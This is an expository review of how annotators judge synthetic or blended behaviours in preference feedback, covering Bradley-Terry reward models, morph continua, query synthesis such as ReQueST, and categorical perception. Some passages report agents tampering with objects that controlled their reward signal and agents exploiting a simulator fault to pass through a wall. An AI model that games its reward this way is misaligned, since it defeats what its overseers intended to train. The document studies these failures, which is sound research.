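# How people judge synthetic in-between behaviours when giving preference feedback

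## Preference labels, reward models and in-between behaviours

Preference feedback is a way of training a machine by showing people two examples of its behaviour and asking which they prefer. Engineers use it when they cannot easily express what they want as a formula, and they have applied it to simulated robots, real drones and language models. Some of the behaviours people judge are mixtures that a computer has made from other behaviours, and people may judge these differently from behaviours they have seen before.

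An in-between behaviour is a mixture of two known behaviours, or a generated behaviour that falls between two recognised kinds. For example, a programmer can blend a simulated two-legged robot's walk and run, weighted equally, to compute a gait halfway between them. An annotator (the person who supplies the judgments) then has to pick the better of two clips, one showing the walk and the other the blend. The annotator may pick the walk because it is a better way to cross a room, because the blend looks odd, or because they could not decide and clicked on the left-hand clip. The preference label is the same in all three cases because it records only which behaviour the annotator chose.

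### From a choice to a reward model

The usual alternative to asking people is to hand-write a reward, a formula that scores behaviour, but this is hard to do well. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) had one person write such a formula for drone loops and then compare pairs of simulated flights by eye. Excluding ties, the person's choices matched the formula's ranking on 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

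*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows. People compare clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds to answer each query (a behaviour, or pair of behaviours, that an annotator sees and labels). A neural network called a reward model learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the preferred clips get higher totals. The agent practises to raise its score, and annotators compare new clips from that practice. With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour.

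The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule. Write r(A) for the score of behaviour A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the walk scores one point more than the blend, the probability that an annotator picks the walk is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of three gives 0.95.

Training applies the rule in reverse, estimating scores from choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. Each label for the walk widens the gap between walk and blend by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and each label for the blend narrows it by an amount proportional to P. At a gap of one, the two amounts are proportional to 0.27 and 0.73. The widening and narrowing cancel when the share of labels for the walk equals P, so if 73 in 100 annotators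 choose the walk, the gap settles near one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the gaps have meaning.

One of the rule's two assumptions is that each behaviour has a single score, whatever it is compared with. Gaps between scores therefore add up. If the walk scores one point above the blend and the blend scores one point above the run, the walk must score two points above the run, and annotators should choose it over the run 88% of the time. This assumption rules out an annotator who attends to steadiness when comparing the walk with the blend and to speed when comparing the walk with the run.

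The other assumption is that errors depend only on the gap between scores. Under this assumption, annotators should split their votes evenly between two nearly identical walks, and also between a walk and a confusing blend with the same score, even though they see the first pair as equal and don't know how to judge the second. This seems the more worrying of the two assumptions for in-between behaviours, because a blend can be hard to judge even when its value isn't close to that of the behaviour it is compared with.

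*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that labels on different pairs must be independent and must not depend on who is judging, and warns that real data often break these conditions. Training still produces scores when the conditions fail. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores are the closest fit the rule allows, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data. Labels from the same annotators could therefore produce different scores depending on how many of their queries contained a blend.

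Practitioners make small changes to the rule. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equal, which gives each clip half a vote, or as impossible to compare, which removes the pair. They also assume that one response in ten is random, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95 however large the gap. In the drone study, the annotator could answer "I can't tell", so Merk and colleagues needed 1,064 pairs to collect 1,000 labels. A forced choice, which doesn't allow "equal" or "cannot tell" as an answer, turns these cases into ordinary votes.

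### Where in-between behaviours come from

The simplest blends average what the viewer sees. Averaging the pixels of two robot videos shows two faint robots on top of each other. An early attempt to have people label computed in-between images of handwritten digits failed because the images were so hard to recognise. Averaging joint positions works much better. Giese and Lappe (2002), in *Measurement of generalization fields for the recognition of biological motion*, marked twelve points on a filmed actor and matched each moment of one movement to the corresponding moment of another. They then took weighted averages of both position and timing, so that a stride blends with a stride at the same phase.

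Roboticists also blend the programs that produce movement. *Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) averages the target motions and the outputs of two walking controllers on a two-legged robot. *Adaptive Tracking of a Single-Rigid-Body Character in Various Environments* (2023) comes closest to the walk-run example. Its animated character goes from a fast walk at 1.8 metres per second to a run at 3.6 as the mixing weight rises from 0 to 1, and fixed weights between those values produce new intermediate gaits.

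In-between behaviours can also come from a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. The model compresses each movement into a short list of numbers, which is a point in its latent space. A programmer can then pick a point between two known movements and decode it into a new movement. *Gaitor* (Mitchell, Merkt and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to steer a four-legged robot between gaits. A system can also search such a model for clips that would be informative to label, as in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019). The search in that paper also rewards realism, because otherwise the clips can become incomprehensible to the person judging them.

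Blending can also happen in the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train several copies of one network on different rewards and then average their weights. Steering changes a network's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports attempts to make a real robot arm carry a toy seal to a plate more slowly or more quickly. An engineer can set the strength of the steering to any level.

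Many in-between behaviours arise without blending, because agents pass through them while learning. For example, Merk and colleagues' drones often got stuck at a half-flip. It is hard to avoid labelling such clips, because collecting labels only at the start of training can work poorly. When Christiano and colleagues did this, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

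In all these methods, "halfway" describes a setting of the generator, and the resulting behaviour may not be halfway between the two originals. In the four-legged robot, the dial runs from trot, where diagonally opposite legs swing together, to pace, where the legs on one side swing together. Its midpoint is a crawl, in which one foot swings at a time. A viewer would see a third gait rather than a blend of the two. This was partly by design, because Mitchell and colleagues gave the crawl the middle label during training, but gaits absent from the training data also appeared on either side of it.

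The value of a blend can also be higher or lower than the midpoint between its endpoints' values. Rame and colleagues found that averaged networks generally scored at least as high as their parents' average, provided the parents started from the same pre-trained network. The two-legged robot coped with rougher ground when it mixed two stride lengths according to its current speed than when it did not. Steering can also make performance much worse. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated robot arm completed about 71% of its tasks unsteered and as few as 1.8% under a strong fixed push. An annotator may therefore be right to dislike a halfway blend, or to prefer it to both endpoints.

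### Morph continua and how people perceive them

Perception researchers use blends to find where one category ends and another begins. A morph continuum is a series of stimuli that changes in equal physical steps from one endpoint to another, and each stimulus is called a morph. For the robot, the continuum might be six clips containing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% run.

To get an identification curve, a researcher shows the morphs one at a time, asks whether each is a walk or a run, and plots the share of "run" answers against the percentage of run in the clip. The category boundary is the point where the two answers are equally likely. If the boundary lies at 60% run, most people will call the halfway blend a walk. Giese and Lappe ran a test of this kind in which seven people watched blends of walking, running, limping and marching, shown as moving dots, and pressed one of four keys to name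 each blend. The probability of each name changed smoothly with the mixing weights. "Walking" covered more of the blends than any other name, which is a reason not to expect the boundary at an equal mix.

A smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the naming task was a forced choice. Six people did the same task with blends of walking, boxing, aerobics and knee bends, and their naming also changed gradually, even though most of these blends looked unnatural to them. For the blends of gaits, a weighted average of the endpoints' naturalness ratings predicted the blends' ratings well (r² = 0.74), and blending did not clearly lower the ratings. For the blends with exercises, the same average explained almost none of the variation (r² = 0.001), and ratings dipped in the middle. The samples are small, and the participants were not choosing which movement they preferred. Still, this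 evidence suggests that a halfway walk-run is a fairly benign case and that blends of less similar behaviours deserve more suspicion.

A discrimination test measures whether people can tell two morphs apart. The researcher shows pairs that are the same physical distance apart on the continuum and records how often people notice a difference. If people notice it more often when the pair straddles a category boundary than when both morphs fall within one category, the effect is called categorical perception.

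It is hard to know whether the steps are equal. Giese, Thornton and Edelman (2008), in *Metrics of the perception of body movement*, showed eleven people pairs of stick figures from different angles and asked whether the gaits were the same. In another experiment, fourteen people judged which of two pairs of gaits was more alike. The researchers used the answers to draw maps that place gaits close together if people confuse them or find them similar. The maps kept the general layout of the mixing weights but distorted it. In the experiment with pairs of pairs, distances between the joints' actual paths matched the map far better than the weights did, with a misfit of 0.05 against 0.41. Giese and colleagues point out that what a weight means depends on the blending algorithm. A jump in discrimination between 40% and 60% run could therefore come from the arithmetic of the blend rather than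 from a category boundary.

Neither test measures preference. People can easily tell two gaits apart and like them equally, or name a blend without hesitation and still think it a poor way to move.

### Valid labels, noise and artefacts

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, unlike the right answers in a mathematical dataset. Anyone using the data therefore has to decide which labels to trust. A valid label reflects the annotator's evaluation of the behaviour itself, so it doesn't change with irrelevant differences in display, order or wording. For example, if an annotator chooses the walk because the blended gait catches its toe on every third step, they should still choose the walk when the clips swap sides or the camera moves.

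Noise is variation that averages out when annotators answer the same query many times. An annotator who looks away during the clip and guesses will choose the blend about as often as the walk, so collecting more labels helps.

An artefact is a consistent shift in labels caused by how the stimulus was made or the question was asked. Merk and colleagues warn that judgments of drone manoeuvres depend on the viewpoint. Suppose a robot's walk is always shown from the side, where its steps are easy to follow, and the blend is always shown from the front. If 73 in 100 annotators choose the walk because of the viewpoint alone, the Bradley-Terry fit will show a gap of one point, the same as it would for a real preference. Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of the same error. Researchers could detect it by swapping the viewpoints and checking whether the labels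 change.

Some labels are hard to classify as valid or as artefacts. Averaging joint positions can make a foot slide along the floor when it should be planted. Marking the blend down for sliding gives a valid label if the robot would slide the same way under simulated physics, but an artefact if the sliding exists only in the animation. The annotator cannot tell which from the clip. It is even harder to classify a label from an annotator who dislikes the blend because it is neither a walk nor a run. That dislike could persist through every change of camera, order and wording, and still fade after an hour of watching the robot move.

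## Asking people about behaviours a machine has made up

An annotator judging a halfway gait may be seeing a movement that no robot or person has ever made. Engineers could avoid this difficulty by showing only recordings, but they use made-up behaviours mainly because one well-chosen synthetic question can provide as much information as dozens of ordinary ones. Constructing a new stimulus to ask about, instead of choosing an existing one, is called query synthesis, and researchers have been trying it on human judges since the early 1990s.

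### Finding a boundary by halving

Suppose an engineer has one clip that people call a walk and another that they call a run, and wants to find the boundary between them where the name changes. The engineer first shows people an equal blend of the two. If they call it a walk, the boundary must be above 50% run, so the next clip is 75% run. Each answer halves the remaining interval, and seven answers shrink it to 100/2⁷, or 0.78 percentage points. If the engineer picked blends at random instead, it would take about 255 labels before the two blends on either side of the boundary were, on average, that close together.

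*Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, used halving to train neural networks. Each hidden unit (an internal element of the network) divides the space of possible inputs with a flat surface and gives a different output on each side. If the network treats two examples differently, at least one surface must pass between them. Baum and Lang queried midpoints between such examples until they had a point on the surface, then found more points nearby. In a space of n dimensions, n points fix the surface, as two points fix a line on a page. On two problems with 100 and 200 inputs, the usual training method was stuck at 90% accuracy on its training examples after 150 hours of computing. Halving reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half.

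The answers in these experiments came from a computer function, which can respond to any input. Even so, the parity task, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, needed special treatment. A point halfway between two such strings also contains halves, so the question has no answer. Baum and Lang extended the definition of parity to fractions, and their network learned the 200-digit version to 99.7% accuracy. Nobody can extend the definition in advance for human judges, who may have firm views about walks and runs but none about a blend of the two until somebody asks.

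The saving also has a theoretical limit. Freund, Seung and colleagues, crediting Eisenberg and Rivest, point out that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples a learner needs for a general guarantee of accuracy on new ones. Intuitively, a made-up blend carries no information about how often similar behaviours occur.

### A blur between a 5 and a 7

Lang and Baum tried and failed in 1992 to have people label in-between digits. They used the same halving method, but with people instead of a computer function supplying the answers. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

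One possible explanation is that people recognised nothing in the picture, because a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7 may look like neither. Angluin and colleagues offer another, citing studies in cognitive psychology which find that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Better blending could fix the first problem but not the second, because it can't give people a sharp boundary they don't have. We can't tell from the digit experiment which explanation is right, because its queries were both blurred and close to a boundary.

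Halving makes this worse because it puts most of the questions where people are least sure. If the true boundary is at 60% run, the seven queries fall at 50, 75, 62.5, 56.3, 59.4, 60.9 and 60.2% run. The last five are within four percentage points of the boundary.

A wrong answer causes limited error when the blends vary only from walk to run. If people wrongly call the 62.5% blend a walk, the search finishes just above 62.5%, only about 2.5 points too high. In general, the estimate is off by about the distance between the boundary and the mislabelled blend. Errors grow in a search through images of digits, which have hundreds of pixels. Baum and Lang found the points that define each boundary surface by taking small steps away from the first point. If two points on a line are one unit apart, and each is off by half a unit on opposite sides of the line, the line tilts by 45 degrees. Inconsistent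 answers that ruin a search through images may therefore still be tolerable along a single walk-run continuum.

### Allowing for bad answers

Theorists responded by asking how much an algorithm can learn when some of the answers are bad. Angluin and colleagues compare two imperfect teachers. One sometimes replies "I don't know" but is otherwise correct, and the other sometimes gives a wrong answer without warning. Both always give the same reply to the same question, so the errors persist, as artefacts do, and asking again doesn't help.

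Angluin and colleagues proved that anything an algorithm can learn efficiently from a teacher who makes errors can also be learned efficiently from a teacher who admits ignorance. They didn't settle whether the reverse is true, but they constructed a case in which learning from the teacher who makes errors takes vastly more queries. Their algorithms can also submit a finished guess and get back a reliable counterexample, which nobody training a reward model can do. The proofs therefore don't carry over directly, but they are still a reason to be wary of forced choice.

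They also allow the finished classifier to give any label to inputs the teacher didn't know how to label. They reason that if a person can't say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the machine calls it.

Blum, Chalasani, Goldman and Slonim gave this idea a geometric form in 1995, in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*. Their model has a radius r around the boundary between positive and negative examples, and it makes two assumptions:

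- A query further than r from the boundary gets a correct answer. A query within r may get a wrong answer or the answer "don't care".
- Real examples never fall within r of the boundary. In symbols, if d(x) is the distance of an example x from the boundary, P(d(x) ≤ r) = 0.

Together these conditions make halving safe again. Suppose the walk-run boundary is at 60% and r is ten points, so that people answer unreliably between 50% and 70%. The search still finishes within about ten points of the boundary, however badly they answer in that range. No real clip lies there, so the error hardly matters. Blum and colleagues showed that a version of Baum's method works under these conditions for regions bounded by two flat surfaces.

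### When the agent can go where the labels are bad

The assumption that real examples aren't near the boundary is reasonable for a machine that sorts post. Some people write a 5 that looks like a 7, but this is rare, and training the machine doesn't change people's handwriting.

Training an agent on a reward model is different, because the agent chooses its own behaviour. Suppose annotators give good labels for gaits below 50% run and above 70%, and the reward model scores those gaits correctly, with a best score of two points at 80%. Between 50 and 70% its scores are guesses, and it gives three points to a 60% blend that deserves zero. Testing the reward model on recordings of real walks and runs would reveal no error, because none of the recorded gaits fall in that range. An agent that maximises the score will still settle on the 60% blend, so training will lead it into the badly labelled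 range every time.

This argument applies to any region with poor labels, not just one around a category boundary, provided the agent can reach it and the reward model overrates something there. Agents also pass through half-learned behaviours on the way to good ones, as the drones stuck at a half-flip did, so some agents will enter such regions even before the reward model rewards them for doing so.

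In a small example from Reddy and colleagues, a simulated agent has to reach a circular goal on a flat map and avoid a circular trap. The initial demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good positions further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that positions even further up and to the right were better. When the researchers searched for the positions with the highest predicted reward, the search went past the goal to the far corner.

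Recent systems give agents even more room to depart from recorded behaviour. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent practises entirely inside a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to simulate the environment. The agent maximises a learned reward, with the stated aim of improving on the recorded behaviour. The reward model learned from rewards in a dataset rather than from people's choices, but its scores can also be wrong for behaviours unlike those in its training data.

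Engineers can respond by keeping the agent away from unfamiliar behaviour, for example by penalising it wherever the models are uncertain. In effect, this enforces the assumption that Blum and colleagues made. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, note that it also reduces exploration and weakens generalisation to new situations. The alternative is to go back to people and ask them to label made-up behaviours from the unfamiliar region.

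### Searching for clips worth labelling

Reddy and colleagues built a system called ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") to do this. It starts from a generative model trained on recordings of largely random behaviour. The model assigns a probability to each starting state, and to each next state given the current state and action. Multiplying these gives the probability p(τ) of a whole clip τ. A clip of a car turning gently has a fairly high probability, while one of a car jumping sideways has a very low one.

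The system then searches for clips to show the user. It runs four separate searches, each of which maximises a different quantity J:

- Uncertainty, measured by how much four copies of the reward model disagree about the clip.
- Predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good.
- Negative predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
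- Novelty, measured by distance from the clips that the user has already labelled.

The user marks each step of each clip as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model trains on the new labels, and the searches start again. In the Car Racing video game, a good step is worth 10 points, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. If the reward model gives a step a 70% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its reward is 7 − 0.1, or 6.9. The user labels individual steps rather than choosing between two clips, although Reddy and colleagues say that pairwise comparisons could replace these labels.

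To keep the clips comprehensible, each search actually maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where λ sets the importance of realism. Take two invented clips. An odd one has J = 5 and log p = −30, and a plausible one has J = 3 and log p = −10. With λ at 0.05 the odd clip wins by 3.5 to 2.5. With λ at 0.2 the plausible clip wins by 1 to −1. The choice flips at λ = 0.1.

The uncertainty search is the most likely to produce in-between behaviours. On the flat map, its queries gathered along the edges of the goal and the trap. In Car Racing, the queries showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. For handwritten digits, they were coherent but ambiguous images, so a better generator had removed the blur that made Lang and Baum's attempt fail, but not the ambiguity.

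Such a query is worth asking when the four reward models disagree about a clip that a person can judge at a glance, because the label then takes little effort and is informative. If the person can't decide either, the label may be little better than random. J measures only the disagreement between models, so the search can't distinguish these cases, but Reddy and colleagues suggest that users can do so by watching the queries.

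#### How much realism helps

Reddy and colleagues tested different values of λ on all three tasks. For digits, an intermediate value worked best. In navigation they compared only the extremes, and λ = 0, which puts no pressure on queries to be realistic, did much better. They had designed the task to favour it. The agent started training in one corner, far from the trap, and queries that obeyed the agent's speed limit could not reach the trap. In Car Racing the strictest setting, λ = ∞, worked best. It requires every frame to follow from the one before according to the generative model. Even high finite values had produced incomprehensible clips, so the researchers also began each clip from a real frame.

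The benefit of made-up queries also depended on the test conditions. The digit task trained on images of 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, and the navigation task moved the agent's starting point to the opposite corner. Under these shifts, ReQueST did far better than methods that showed users only what the agent did in the training environment. In navigation, its reward model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained by the other methods failed 75% of the time. When Reddy and colleagues tested on the training conditions instead, ReQueST did no better than the other methods on either task, and sometimes did worse. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST did better even without a shift, mostly because the other methods' clips were monotonous and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

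Reddy and colleagues simulated all their users, so these results do not show whether people can judge the clips. For digits, the simulated user was a program that finds the most similar labelled images and copies their label. It labels any image, however unclear, and always gives the same image the same label. For navigation, the simulated user checked whether a position lay inside a circle. Lang and Baum's problem could not have arisen in either task. Reddy and colleagues explain the Car Racing result partly by saying that unrealistic clips are hard for a user to interpret. That is plausible, but no user's confusion affected their results. If real people are less accurate on strange clips, the best λ for them is probably higher than the best λ for a program.

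### Real people, blurry apples

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had paid contractors give the feedback. The agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the arena it can fall off the edge, and in another it must avoid touching some red blocks.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a world model on their recordings. Contractors then labelled clips generated by the world model, drawing a reward sketch for each clip, a curve that scores every moment. One contractor sketched 500 clips of random behaviour in eight hours. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches, searched for clips that it scored especially high or low, and had one contractor sketch 200 of them in two hours.

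The labels were good enough to be useful. In the cliff-edge arena, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had more than 900 falls even in the best case. The remaining falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random movement and three for the ordinary method. In the arena with red blocks, agents trained with the ordinary method learned to tamper with the blocks, which controlled their reward signal. Only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task.

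This is much better evidence than simulated users can give, but it covers only one kind of labelling. Contractors had instructions to draw 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, up to 10 for a very close one, and −10 near a cliff edge or a red block. They were therefore estimating distances by a rule, not judging whether the agent was behaving well. Rahtz and colleagues also searched only for high and low predicted reward. They left out the uncertainty search, so contractors never saw the one type of query that targets ambiguous behaviour.

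Blur still made apples appear and disappear as the agent moved, and over long sequences it could turn the scene into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues say that this harmed the feedback as well as the agent. Contractors were told to sketch 0 whenever a video was too blurry to follow, and to treat an apple as absent if they weren't sure it was there. But 0 was also the score for staring at a wall, so the reward model couldn't distinguish moments when nothing good or bad was happening from moments when the contractor couldn't tell what was happening.

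That could affect what the agent does, because it plans by simulating 128 possible futures in the same world model, scoring their frames and acting on the best future. A future that dissolves into blur may score about the same as a view of a wall, and much better than a future with a visible cliff edge. If the agent is heading over that edge, the blur has hidden it. An option to mark frames as unusable would have distinguished blurred frames from views like the wall.

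A single contractor did each round of sketching, so there is no way to tell how far the contractors would have agreed with each other. To check for mistakes, Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on the sketches, looked at the ones it fitted worst, corrected them and repeated the process. This catches slips, such as a forgotten −10, but is much less likely to catch a misreading that the contractor makes every time, because the small model would learn it too.

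Performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches, so a lack of feedback doesn't seem to have held the agent back. The researchers suspected that the quality of the generated clips mainly caused the reward model's remaining errors. The type of feedback mattered more than the amount. When contractors only marked moments as good, neutral or unsafe, as in the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so contractors had very few moments to mark as good.

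### People's choices between simulated clips

Later work is closer to ordinary preference feedback. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) generates pairs of clips from a learned model, so people can compare behaviours without anyone running the robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a 2025 system, Sim-OPRL, that also collects preferences on simulated clips to train a reward model.

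Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test with real people in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They used Car Racing again, but replaced the search with a person who drives the car inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately including some bad driving. The system cuts the drives into short clips and pairs them at random, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.

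Using human drives was quicker than searching for clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues' version of ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, so a user would have waited about four hours for 75 of them. The human drives were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity against 14.4 for the searched clips. With the same good, neutral and unsafe labels, agents trained on the human drives scored higher on average, but the evidence for a real difference was weak (p = 0.06, with ten test runs per method). The human drives may also be easier to judge, since a person made each manoeuvre on purpose, but the study didn't test this.

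The comparison between types of label was clearer. A choice between two clips took about seven seconds, and a label of "good", "neutral" or "unsafe" took less than two. After 20 minutes of labelling, agents trained on choices still drove considerably better than agents trained on the quicker labels. So choices between clips from a world model can train an agent well, at least when the clips show a car on a road and people know what good driving looks like.

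Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked whether each clip was safe, and gave choices made for safety more weight in training. With 500 labelled pairs, this significantly reduced the time the car spent on the grass. It also made the car slow down at corners and cover less of the track.

One of their experiments bears on how realistic a clip has to be. They rebuilt the world model from 25 recordings instead of 600, then collected new drives and new labels. The rebuilt model could barely reproduce a bend in the road, yet the agent got worse by surprisingly little. With only ten recordings, the agent could hardly drive. A crude clip may be good enough as long as it preserves what people are judging, which here was whether the car was on grey road or green grass. Judging a halfway gait depends on balance and timing, which a crude clip might lose first.

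They also give a reason for not replacing people with a program. The game's own scoring rule applies to the real game and does not correspond to scenes inside the world model. Many made-up behaviours have the same problem. If a blended gait exists only as a clip, researchers have no true score to compare the label with, so they have to judge the label's validity in other ways, such as by bringing in another annotator. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second person label one full set of queries to study the effect of differing opinions.

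Other recent systems use far fewer human judgments. *PRIMT* (2025) uses large pre-trained models to create and judge clips. When one clip clearly wins, a language model writes slightly altered versions of it, and training treats these as worse than the original. *WorldReward* (2026) trains its reward model mainly on judgments from two commercial vision-language models, with people correcting some of them. Its test set is 760 pairs of generated clips labelled by people. Separate labels record which clip follows the commands better, which looks better and which has better motion, so a clip that turns correctly can still be rated better at following commands when its picture is smeared.

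The labels in *WorldReward* are about simulation quality, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that this is often the right thing to ask about. Their example is a maze in which one simulated agent walks round a wall in seven steps and another passes through it in three. An annotator who is asked which agent does the task better may well pick the one that goes through the wall, and a reward model trained on that label would reward the agent for exploiting a fault in the simulator. The same annotator should pick the agent that walks round the wall if asked which clip is more realistic.

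Answers to the realism question can also be used to repair the world model. This method keeps the usual Bradley-Terry rule but scores each clip by the log of its probability under the world model, so each label makes the realistic clip more probable and the unrealistic one less so. With 1,600 labels aimed at the moves where the model was least certain, accuracy on a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the same number of labels evenly gave 93.2%. Building a simple world model from scratch this way took about a million labels.

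A program that knew the maze's true rules supplied all of these labels, so it is only a prediction that human annotators would prefer the shortcut through the wall. They might object to the impossible move whichever question they were asked.

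## How category boundaries distort perceived differences

To choose between two clips, an annotator has to see how they differ. Because of categorical perception, the step at which "walk" becomes "run" may look bigger than an equal step from one walk to another. Annotators would then choose consistently between clips on opposite sides of the boundary and almost at random between clips on the same side, and a reward model trained on these choices would represent this pattern as a difference in value. The claim about preference labels is a prediction, because the evidence comes from people naming sounds, telling colours apart and estimating how mixed a picture looks.

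### Naming sounds and telling them apart

In 1957 Alvin Liberman and colleagues synthesised a series of speech sounds that ran from "b" through "d" to "g". They asked listeners to name each sound and tested which sounds the listeners could tell apart. The names changed abruptly at two points in the series, and listeners were best at telling sounds apart at those same points. Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan (2009), in *The Influence of Categories on Perception*, call this experiment the classic demonstration of categorical perception.

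Many later experiments vary voice onset time, the delay between when a speaker releases a consonant and when the vocal cords start to vibrate. In English the delay is close to 0 milliseconds for a "b" and around 60 for a "p", with the boundary at about 20. Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray (2022), in *Moving away from deficiency models*, explain that under categorical perception listeners easily tell a delay of 10 from one of 30 but have trouble telling 40 from 60, because they hear both as "p".

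Liberman and colleagues measured discrimination with the ABX test. The listener hears two different sounds, A and B, then a third, X, and has to say which of the two it matches. If people perceived only the category of each sound, their scores could be predicted from how they label the sounds.

To see how, imagine the same test with gaits. People call gait A a run with probability a, and gait B a run with probability b. A viewer who remembers only names can match X by name when A and B have different names, and has to guess when they have the same name. The expected share of correct answers works out as

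½ × (1 + (a − b)²)

Suppose people call a blend "a run" 2% of the time when it is 20% run, 10% of the time when it is 40% run, and 90% of the time when it is 60% run. If they relied only on these names to tell blends apart, they would be correct 50.3% of the time for the 20% and 40% blends, hardly better than guessing, and 82% of the time for the 40% and 60% blends.

Liberman's listeners consistently did slightly better than this kind of prediction from names alone. Other stimuli give weaker or less regular effects. People can tell versions of the same vowel apart better than versions of the same consonant, and the peaks at vowel boundaries are clearest in tasks that strain memory. With colours, speakers of English, Russian, Berinmo and Himba show peaks at the boundaries between colour words in their own language. Blends of facial expressions usually produce peaks where people switch from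 one emotion's name to another's.

People can also acquire categories during an experiment without any training. Feldman and colleagues review studies where this happened, including one on blends of unfamiliar faces in which the new categories seemed to correspond to the two ends of the continuum. An annotator who labels hundreds of clips blended from one walk and one run might also learn a boundary, even with no previous opinion about how robots move.

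### Why a sensible observer would distort differences

Feldman and colleagues explain the effect as the result of listeners making a sensible guess about which sound the speaker meant to make, given that noise has altered it on the way. Speakers aim for the middle of a category more often than for its edges, so it makes sense to guess that the intended sound was a little closer to the middle than the one that arrived. Two sounds in the same category therefore seem closer together, while two sounds on opposite sides of a boundary seem further apart because each shifts towards the middle of its own category.

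In the model each category is a bell curve. The category variance measures how much the intended sounds differ from their category's mean, and the noise variance measures how much noise alters them. The guess with the smallest average squared error is

perceived value = (category variance × signal + noise variance × expected category mean) / (category variance + noise variance)

The expected category mean is an average of the category means, weighted by the probability that the signal came from each category.

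For a gait example, let 0 be a typical walk and 1 a typical run. Let both variances be 0.04, and let walks and runs be equally common. Signals from each category then vary around its mean with a variance of 0.08, and the probability that a signal s came from a run is

1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2s) / 0.16))

A signal of 0.4 has a 0.22 probability of coming from the category with mean 1. The other category's mean is 0, so the expected category mean is also 0.22, and the viewer perceives the signal as (0.04 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.22) / 0.08, or 0.31. By symmetry, the viewer perceives a signal of 0.6 as 0.69, so the two gaits look 0.38 apart although they are physically 0.2 apart.

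Gaits at 0.1 and 0.3 are also 0.2 apart, but both are probably walks. The viewer perceives them as 0.053 and 0.188, only about 0.13 apart, so the other pair looks nearly three times as far apart.

Reducing the noise reduces the distortion. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the pair across the boundary looks 0.31 apart and the pair of walks looks 0.16 apart. A listening experiment by Feldman and colleagues supported this link. If it also holds for video, blurry clips from a world model should exaggerate boundaries more than clean recordings do.

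The categories also have to be distinct. In the model, differences at the boundary look larger than they are only if the two category means are more than two standard deviations apart, with both sources of variance included. In the gait example, the means are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. If both variances were 0.16 instead, the pair across the boundary would look 0.18 apart and the pair of walks would look 0.16 apart, so the boundary would have little effect. A sharp perceived step is therefore more likely between behaviours that people rarely see mixed than between behaviours such as a slow walk and a brisk one.

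Feldman and colleagues tested the model against an earlier experiment with 13 vowels, spaced evenly from the vowel in "beet" towards the "e" category. Listeners released a button as soon as they heard a difference between two vowels, and their speed indicated how far apart the vowels seemed. Neighbouring vowels sounded closer together near the ends of the series than in the middle. The model reproduced these perceived distances very closely. The researchers adjusted only the ratio between the two variances, since the category means and total variance came from other measurements.

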